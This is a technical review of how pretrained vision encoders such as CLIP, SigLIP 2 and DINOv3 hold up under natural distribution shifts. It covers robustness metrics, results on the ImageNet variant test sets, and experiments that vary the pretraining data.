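# How well pretrained vision encoders withstand natural changes in images, and what this means for systems built on them

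## What vision encoders are and how their robustness is measured

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use in place of the image. Two photographs of dogs should have embeddings that are close together, and both should be far from the embedding of a bridge. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of an embedding depends on the model. In Meta's DINOv3 family, it ranges from 384 numbers for an encoder with 22 million weights to 4,096 for one with about 7 billion, according to the model list in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). Most current encoders also produce a separate embedding for each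 small patch of the image, which programs use to outline objects or estimate depth.

An encoder needs a second component, the task head, to turn its output into an answer. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, write the complete system as *h*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the image, *f* the encoder and *h* the head. The head may be a classifier that sorts tissue slides, a detector that draws boxes around cars, or a language model that answers questions about a photograph. Because pretraining is expensive, many teams build their heads on the same few encoders, which are called foundation models because one broadly trained network serves many tasks. If such an encoder discards information that matters in pictures from a new scanner or a new country, no head built on it can recover that information.

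### How pretraining works

The oldest method of pretraining uses labelled images. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.28 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Engineers put a linear classifier on top of the encoder and adjust the weights of both to raise the probability of the correct class. They can then remove the classifier and keep the encoder. This training rewards only the distinctions in the label list, which can be crude. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, so training does not push the encoder to distinguish between them.

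Captions offer a wider vocabulary than class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder with a shared embedding space. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, raising the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the roughly one billion false pairings within the batch. The team first tried training the model to write out the captions, but switched to matching because the model learned to recognise ImageNet classes far more efficiently that way. SigLIP, a later model from Google, keeps the two encoders but changes the loss function. CLIP is trained to pick out each image's text from the whole batch, whereas SigLIP is trained to decide separately whether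 each pairing is a match, as Xia and Liu (2026) explain in *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a set of university lecture slides.

DINO encoders are trained without text. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) cut two large and eight small crops from each picture. They trained a "student" network to match its outputs for its crops to those of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Crops of one picture differ in framing and scale but mostly share a subject, so matching the outputs encourages the encoder to represent the subject. In a second objective, some patches are hidden from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's features for those patches.

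Encoders increasingly combine these recipes. SigLIP 2 adds captioning, student-teacher training and masked prediction to the matching objective, and Xia and Liu remark that using so many ingredients makes it harder to tell which one produced a gain. Comparisons between models trained with different recipes, such as CLIP and DINO, have the same problem because the models differ in training signal and usually also in data and size.

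### One photograph, three routes to an answer

Suppose a wildlife camera takes a night photograph of a deer, and a ranger wants software to decide between deer, boar and fox.

In zero-shot classification, the ranger supplies only the class names. CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a deer" and the two other phrases into embeddings, and its image encoder does the same for the photograph. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and each phrase's. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a factor learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the results into probabilities. If the similarities are 0.27 for deer, 0.24 for boar and 0.20 for fox (invented figures) and the factor is 100, deer gets a probability of about 95%. The wording of the phrases also affects the result. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and adding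 "A photo of a" to the bare class names raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. A zero-shot mistake may therefore come from the text even when the image embedding is sound. An encoder trained on images alone cannot do zero-shot classification until someone fits a text encoder to it.

A linear probe uses labelled examples instead of class names. The ranger gathers labelled photographs from existing cameras, runs them through the frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and trains a simple classifier on the output. For each species, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant to get a score. It picks the species with the highest score. The encoder produces the same embedding of the deer photograph as before, and only the method of choosing a species from it has changed. On most of the datasets that Radford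 and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of such a classifier, so the embeddings often held information that classifying by name did not use.

Fine-tuning continues training the encoder itself on the ranger's photographs, which changes the deer's embedding. This usually raises accuracy on the task further. According to Xiao and colleagues, however, it requires memory that grows with the size of the encoder, and it risks eroding what the encoder learned in pretraining. They also survey methods that use fewer resources by training a small add-on and leaving the encoder frozen.

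The choice between these routes matters for studying robustness. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging CLIP because fine-tuning can compensate for a poor pretrained representation and so hide its failures. The routes also differ in how they can pick up shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. If most of the ranger's deer photographs come from a camera facing a fence, a linear probe may learn to rely on the fence, and fine-tuning may build it into the embedding. The zero-shot classifier is not trained on the ranger's photographs, so it cannot learn this shortcut from them, though it may have learned others in pretraining.

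### What counts as a natural shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic change, uses "distribution shift" for any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. A natural distribution shift is one that arises in ordinary use. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) gives lighting, geographic location and the crowdsourcing process as example causes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), on models that combine vision and language, adds the move from everyday photographs to medical images, charts, documents and screenshots.

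Three different things can change. With *x* for the image and *y* for its label:

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance (covariate shift) | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* given *x*) stays | A new scanner gives paler slides; snow covers the forest floor |
| How common each class is (label shift) | P(*y*) changes | Foxes become rare after a hard winter |
| What the labels mean (concept drift) | P(*y* given *x*) changes | A hospital lowers the threshold for calling a lesion malignant |

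Changes in the appearance of images test an encoder most directly. A change in class frequencies does not alter the embedding of any single image, and one can often correct for it in the head by making the classifier more or less likely to predict particular classes. If the labels change meaning, the same image has a new correct answer, which no encoder could supply without new information. In practice, these changes usually occur together. A second hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and pathologists who apply stricter criteria, so a fall in accuracy there does not by itself show that the encoder is at fault.

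Koh and colleagues also distinguish shifts by where the test images come from. They assign each image to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a region, and treat a dataset as a mixture of domains in certain proportions. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training, as when the test images come from a new camera. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but the proportions differ. This matters because a particular user may care only about a region that made up a small part of the training set.

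Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve "natural" for unmodified images and call a shift synthetic when someone has altered existing pictures to test robustness, for instance with noise, blur or simulated fog. Such corruptions are convenient because the correct label stays known and the experimenter can control their strength. But they are a poor substitute for natural shifts. Across 204 models in 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Deliberate attacks resemble natural shifts even less, because an adversary computes a change to the image, often too small for people to notice, to cause a wrong answer. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, also treat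 robustness to distribution shift, distorted input and attack as separate requirements.

These categories are not sharply separated. ImageNet-A consists of real, unretouched photographs, so it is natural by the definition above, but it includes only those that one particular network had misclassified. Results on it partly reflect that selection.

### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is accuracy on the shifted images, which may be all someone needs to choose a model for a known setting. It does not separate robustness from general quality, since a better model tends to do better on both reference and shifted images. The gap, reference accuracy minus shifted accuracy, is an attempt to separate them. It makes sense only if the two test sets are about equally hard and equally well labelled, so Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets that people had checked thoroughly.

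Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a small group. If a model is right on 90% of images from a large group and 50% from a small one (invented figures again), and the small group supplies 5% of the images, its overall accuracy is 88% but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Koh and colleagues use measures like worst-group accuracy for subpopulation shift, where the aim is to do well on every group.

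Effective robustness takes account of a regularity: over many ordinary models, accuracy on a reference test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one rather well. Taori and colleagues therefore count only what exceeds the prediction:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(reference accuracy)

Here β is a curve fitted to models that had no special treatment for robustness. It becomes a straight line when each accuracy *a* is converted to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The equation of the line is logit(β(*a*)) = *w* · logit(*a*) + *b*, with *w* and *b* estimated from the data.

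To see why this differs from the gap, suppose that *w* is 1 and *b* is −1, which are invented values. The shift then cuts a typical model's odds of being right to about 37% of what they were.

| Invented example | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 46.2% | +8.8 points |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 76.8% | −1.8 points |

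Both models lose 15 points. A typical model with A's accuracy on unshifted images would have lost about 24, and one with B's about 13, so A is unusually robust and B slightly less robust than expected. But B is still 20 points more accurate on the shifted images, so most users would reasonably choose it. A treatment can raise effective robustness and still be useless because it lowers accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a treatment causes.

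The measure also depends on the choice of reference set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was test images from YFCC. This happens because a model scores low on a reference set unlike its training data, so the curve predicts a low shifted accuracy, and an ordinary result beats that prediction. Shi and colleagues propose predicting from accuracy on both reference sets at once, which shrinks the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models. The robustness index used in pathology is instead based on which images lie close together in the embeddings.

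### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as some reference data, and out-of-distribution if they do not. For a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, the reference data was clearly ImageNet. For a pretrained encoder, it could be at least two things, the task data used to train a probe or fine-tune the encoder, or the far larger pretraining collection. For example, a sketch of a deer is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on photographs, even though the encoder beneath it may have been pretrained on millions of sketches.

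Some kinds of test image that are rare in ImageNet are more common in LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings that researchers had long treated as out-of-distribution. It found that 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. An encoder may also have learned a style without having seen the particular picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a trained classifier to count renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. By a strict count, they made up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION, some 16 million renditions, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li,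 Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web collections also contain plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so these corruptions are no longer new to encoders trained on such collections.

DINOv3's training data overlaps with ImageNet-like test images partly by design. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion of them for balanced coverage. They then added images that resembled those in chosen seed datasets, as well as ImageNet itself, which makes up a tenth of the training batches. When DINOv3 does well on ImageNet-like test images, it is therefore handling a kind of image it saw in training, although it never received the labels.

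Resemblance to a pretraining image may still be the wrong test of familiarity. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, call a test image "in-pretraining" if its embedding is already close to that of its correct class name before any fine-tuning, and "out-of-pretraining" if it is not. This closeness predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the nearest pretraining image did. But it is nearly a measure of whether the encoder could already classify the image, so the "out-of-pretraining" group may include images that are merely difficult as well as images of an unfamiliar kind. Familiarity can also be a drawback. Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading correlations if the pretraining and test images share them.

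## Comparisons of many models on changed photographs

Most of the evidence on natural shifts in everyday photographs comes from studies that run many already trained models on ImageNet and on a second test set with some or all of the same classes, then compare the accuracies. This takes little compute because researchers don't have to train new models. These studies have relied heavily on five test sets.

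### The five test sets

| Test set | Contents | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 photographs, 1,000 classes | Repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Gathered paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 drawings, 1,000 classes | Searched the web for sketches of each class |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs, 200 classes | Kept only photographs that an older network got wrong |
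| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs, 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Asked people to photograph household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places |

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a new test set meant to involve no shift from the original. Recht and colleagues took new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, and kept to roughly the same upload dates. Paid online workers then picked the pictures that showed each class, following the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, and with 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of this. A decade of tuning models against the same test images is also an unlikely explanation, because the newest models should then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the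 ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

How much harder ImageNet-V2 is than the original test set depends on how its photographs were selected. Each photograph has a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed its class, and Recht and colleagues used different rules for this frequency to make three versions of the test set. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports that model accuracy differs by 14 points between the versions, even though more than 70% of the workers had selected the images in all three. The same paper cites an analysis that attributes much of the original drop in accuracy to noise in these frequencies. A few votes give only a rough estimate, so some photographs that seemed as clear as the originals were actually less clear. Still, Taori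 and colleagues point to an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so any extra difficulty seems to affect networks more than people.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the picture. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) points out that some abstract renderings leave out the natural textures that models rely on. ObjectNet consists of ordinary photographs but shows objects in unusual positions or surroundings, such as a chair on its side or a hammer on a bed.

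Results on ImageNet-A need more caution because its makers kept only photographs on which ResNet-50, for years a standard model, failed. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as less than 15% confidence in the correct class, and puts human accuracy on the set at about 90%. ResNet-50 fails on this set by construction, and networks that resemble it fail on much of it too. Taori and colleagues saw the effect as a bend in their plots. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance, which is 0.5%, on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A different type of model, which makes different mistakes, has an advantage on ImageNet-A that may not carry over to unfiltered photographs.

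### A line through hundreds of models

Taori and colleagues carried out the first very large comparison in 2020. Of the 204 models they tested, 86 had received some treatment meant to raise robustness, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarial examples. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (an *r*² of 1.00 after rounding) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Most of the treatments did not raise accuracy on the changed photographs above what ImageNet accuracy predicted.

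The main exception was training on far more data. On photographs, several models trained this way gained only one or two points of effective robustness, and a network trained on 300 million images gained none. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, at up to 29 points. In 2020 it was reasonable to think that the way to improve results on shifted photographs was to raise accuracy on ImageNet.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how general the pattern was. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on ImageNet, small-image datasets, satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and a pose estimation task. The line appeared in most cases, for nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests as well as neural networks. Training for longer, changing the model's settings or using more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

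The line is straight only on transformed axes. On the original axes, it has to bend near the top because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues used the probit instead of the logit. The probit converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

They also offered a small mathematical model in which such a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each image is a list of *d* numbers. Images of the first class scatter around a centre μ and those of the second around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·*x*. Its probit accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary in units of σ.

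Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(reference accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the component of Δ along θ. In *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/√*d* along any fixed direction, so this term is close to zero when *d* is large. Miller and colleagues simulated the case α/γ = 0.7. In that case, a classifier with 97.7% reference accuracy falls to about 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to about 75.8%.

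The argument assumes that θ contains no information about Δ. If the pretraining data carry information about the shift, the weights can align partly with Δ and the model can be above the line. This is a toy problem with two classes and linear classifiers, and Miller and colleagues did not present it as a description of real photographs. But it suggests that a model could plausibly get above the line by learning from data that the other models never had.

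It also predicts that the linear relationship will fail if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. Adding the same amount of random noise in every direction to small images changes the shape, because real images vary much more in some directions than in others. The fit in that case was poor, with an *R*² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues shaped the noise to vary as the images do, *R*² rose to 0.93.

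The line also failed to hold on some real data. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. On wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images the two groups shared one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher reference accuracy do worse after the shift. Using the line to predict accuracy in a new setting therefore requires evidence that it holds for that kind of shift.

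### CLIP leaves the line

In the same year as Miller and colleagues' study, Radford and colleagues published a comparison of their best zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, which is a larger relative of ResNet-50 and was trained on ImageNet's labels. The two models had the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the line predicted that they would do about equally well on other test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
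|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch are the best sets for computing the gap between reference and shifted accuracy, because both use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-101 loses 76.2 − 64.3 = 11.9 points and CLIP loses 76.2 − 70.1 = 6.1, about half as much. On ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-101 loses 51.0 points and CLIP loses 16.0. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which gives a model fewer ways to be wrong, so the same subtraction would give CLIP a misleading gap of −12.7 points. Taori and colleagues avoided this problem by first restricting ImageNet to the matching classes.

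The ImageNet-V2 row can be checked against the formula that Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet models, in which the new accuracy is 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. For an original accuracy of 76.2%, the formula predicts 64.4%, almost exactly what ResNet-101 scored. CLIP scored about 5.7 points above this prediction. That difference is its effective robustness on this set, and it is larger than any model trained on extra data achieved on photographs in Taori and colleagues' comparison.

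The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is the most striking in the table but probably the least informative, because the images were chosen because a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified them. The differences on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch do not have this flaw, but they could still reflect what CLIP saw in pretraining, since web collections contain many drawings.

The problem with reference sets that Shi and colleagues described also affects this comparison, because ResNet-101 had trained on ImageNet photographs and CLIP had not. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect with CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose classes can be matched to ImageNet's. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and a fresh version of it than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, so part of the usual drop seems to come from fitting the reference data. Two CLIP models in the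 same test were only slightly above the ordinary line, so the size of CLIP's advantage varies a good deal with the shift.

Later comparisons of more models confirmed the result but found limits to it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found higher effective robustness for every CLIP model tested on natural shifts, but generally no improvement on other kinds of shift. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had no training on image-text pairs. They used ImageNet photographs labelled with what is unusual about each one. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, texture and size, but worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. CLIP models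 trained on different data sources also followed different trends, and neither source was better on every factor. A CLIP model with a high average on shifted photographs may therefore still do poorly on images from a camera that often catches animals from behind or half out of the frame.

### Zero-shot scores of current encoders

Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder are two of the strongest current model families with published scores on all five shifted sets. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on all five shifted sets for Meta's models and adds its own tests of SigLIP 2 on the sets missing from the earlier paper. All scores below are zero-shot, and the ObjectNet column uses only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet.

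| Model and size of image encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP of 2021, 0.3 billion weights | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP 2 B, 0.1 billion | 78.2 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 68.9 | 55.0 | 73.6 |
| Perception Encoder B, 0.1 billion | 78.4 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 g, 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
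| Perception Encoder G, 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |

The large models have nearly solved ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They score above 96% on ImageNet-R, and on ImageNet-A they have matched or passed human accuracy of roughly 90%. On ObjectNet they score 88% when tested on only some of its classes. When Bolya and colleagues let the models choose among all 313 classes, Perception Encoder G's score fell to 79.0% and SigLIP 2 g's to 78.1%. The photographs come from the same collection, so the drop is due to the added classes, which give the models more objects to recognise and more wrong answers to choose from.

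Accuracy is lower on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, at about 80% and 77%, and has stopped improving. CoCa, an older proprietary Google model in Bolya and colleagues' comparison, scored 80.7% and 77.6%, slightly above both newer models. Some of the remaining errors on ImageNet-Sketch may be unavoidable, since a black-and-white drawing can omit the markings that separate one dog breed from another.

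Gains on ImageNet-V2 since 2021 have all come from higher general accuracy. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts a score of about 74.6% for a model with the ImageNet accuracy of Perception Encoder G, which actually scores 80.2%, or 5.6 points higher. SigLIP 2 g is also 5.6 points above its prediction, and CLIP was 5.7 points above in 2021. These figures are rough because the formula is extrapolated beyond the models it was fitted to, the best of which had 82.9% on ImageNet. Even so, there is no sign that newer encoders have more effective robustness than CLIP had on this shift, the mildest one.

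The small SigLIP 2 B is two points more accurate than the 2021 CLIP on ImageNet but 22 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Its encoder is about a third the size of CLIP's, and it received images 224 pixels a side, while CLIP received images 336 pixels a side. In Tschannen and colleagues' results, raising this model's resolution from 224 to 512 pixels added 3.0 points on ImageNet and 4.2 on ObjectNet, which suggests that resolution matters more under shift. Someone choosing a small encoder for a phone or a camera should not assume that it is as robust as the large model with the same name.

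### Linear-probe scores

DINOv3 learns from images alone, so comparing it with the other two families calls for a linear probe. Siméoni and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet photographs for each frozen encoder, then tested it on the shifted sets.

| Frozen encoder with linear probe | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
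| SigLIP 2 g | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| AIMv2, 3 billion weights | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2 g, 1.1 billion weights | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |

DINOv3 is close in accuracy to the two encoders that learned from text, and it falls between them on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Its predecessor, DINOv2, was far behind on most of these sets. DINOv3 scores 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet, 10.0 points higher on ImageNet-R and 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. High accuracy on these shifts therefore does not require language supervision, which was an open question when only CLIP had reached such accuracy.

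ImageNet accuracy no longer predicts the other scores in the table well. AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict both image patches and text, scores half a point below DINOv3 on ImageNet but 12.4 points below it on ImageNet-A.

These scores should not be ranked together with the zero-shot scores. When a probe replaces the class names, Perception Encoder G gains 3.9 points on ImageNet but loses 4.3 on ImageNet-R and 8.0 on ObjectNet. The two teams may have set up their tests differently, but the direction of these changes is what would be expected if a classifier trained on ImageNet learns cues specific to ImageNet, a problem that also appears in fine-tuning. Whether ObjectNet counts as nearly solved therefore depends on both the encoder and the method used to get predictions from it.

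Jia and colleagues' April 2026 audit tested 22 models from the wider CLIP family, including versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to withstand deliberate attacks. These fine-tuned versions averaged only 34.17% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, while SigLIP 2 did best. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to attacks barely predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2. A model described as "robust" because it withstands attacks may therefore be the worse choice for a hospital or a wildlife survey.

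### Why the rankings do not explain themselves

These tables can't show why one encoder is more robust than another, because the encoders' training differs in several ways at once. SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection of 10 billion images with text. Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, then briefly on 22 million videos. DINOv3 was trained on fewer images, without captions, and its network is several times larger. Perception Encoder's 1.2-point lead over DINOv3 on ObjectNet could come from any of these differences, or from several that partly cancel out.

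Bolya and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison while they developed their recipe. They kept the data fixed at 2.3 billion pairs, held the computing budget roughly constant, and changed one thing at a time. Finishing the training at a higher resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on an average over ImageNet and the five shifted sets. Cropping, recolouring and flipping the training images more heavily added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. So the training method matters even when the data stay the same. But the larger gain in the average is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a model has more room to improve where its accuracy is lower. Bolya and colleagues do not report effective robustness, which would correct for this.

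Perception Encoder's developers used the average over these six test sets to track the effect of each change to the recipe, so the sets guided the design of the model they are now used to evaluate. Recht and colleagues found little harm from years of such reuse on ImageNet, and the same may be true here. But results on a new collection of photographs would be better evidence of how Perception Encoder handles a shift its developers had not tested during design. Very small differences between encoders also mean little. On ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 images, sampling error alone is close to a percentage point, more than the spread among the top three encoders in the probe table.

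The five sets also cover only some of the ways images can change. All of them show the kinds of objects found in ImageNet, mostly in pictures from the web or from people's homes. Good results on them may not carry over to other images. In an early example from Radford and colleagues, the CLIP model that did so well on sketches and paintings got only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, fewer than a simple linear classifier working on the raw pixels.

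## Experiments that change the pretraining data

To find out why web-trained encoders are more robust, researchers have to train new encoders and change one factor at a time. Because this is expensive, most experiments use between half a million and 60 million images, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million.

### Captions against labels

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, lists five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for matching images with their own captions and separating them from others.

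To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues assembled images that had both a class label and text written by a person. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them from the site. The text included the class name for 94% of these images. They trained one set of models on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels, using the same images and the same type of encoder. On most of the shifted test sets, both sets of models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. When they started the caption training from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

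These models were weak, so a small advantage from captions would be easy to miss. With the full Flickr text, the caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem by removing most of the language from training on YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, which matches altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

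| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in the text | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second had used no language model and only about 11% of the text.

The other possible causes did not explain the robustness either. More images from the same source raise accuracy without raising effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already found. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the model's answers had the same effect. That left the kind of training images as the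 main cause. Captions still help indirectly, because a varied collection is easier to assemble when people don't have to label the images.

### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared different kinds of pretraining images by training CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

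No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources produced the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, and the models fell between the lines for the two sources alone. Training on all 30 million pairs left them on nearly the same intermediate line. A larger mixture can still be more accurate overall, but adding a less suitable source makes models less robust than training on the better source alone.

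Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave results on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture. A team considering a new source can therefore predict this dilution with less compute than a full retraining, by training a model on that source alone and averaging its outputs with those of its existing model.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of web images makes encoders robust. One possibility was that CLIP had trained on images very similar to the test images. In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured this similarity as the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. This is only a correlation, since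 a typical-looking sketch may be easier to recognise and also have more similar images on the web.

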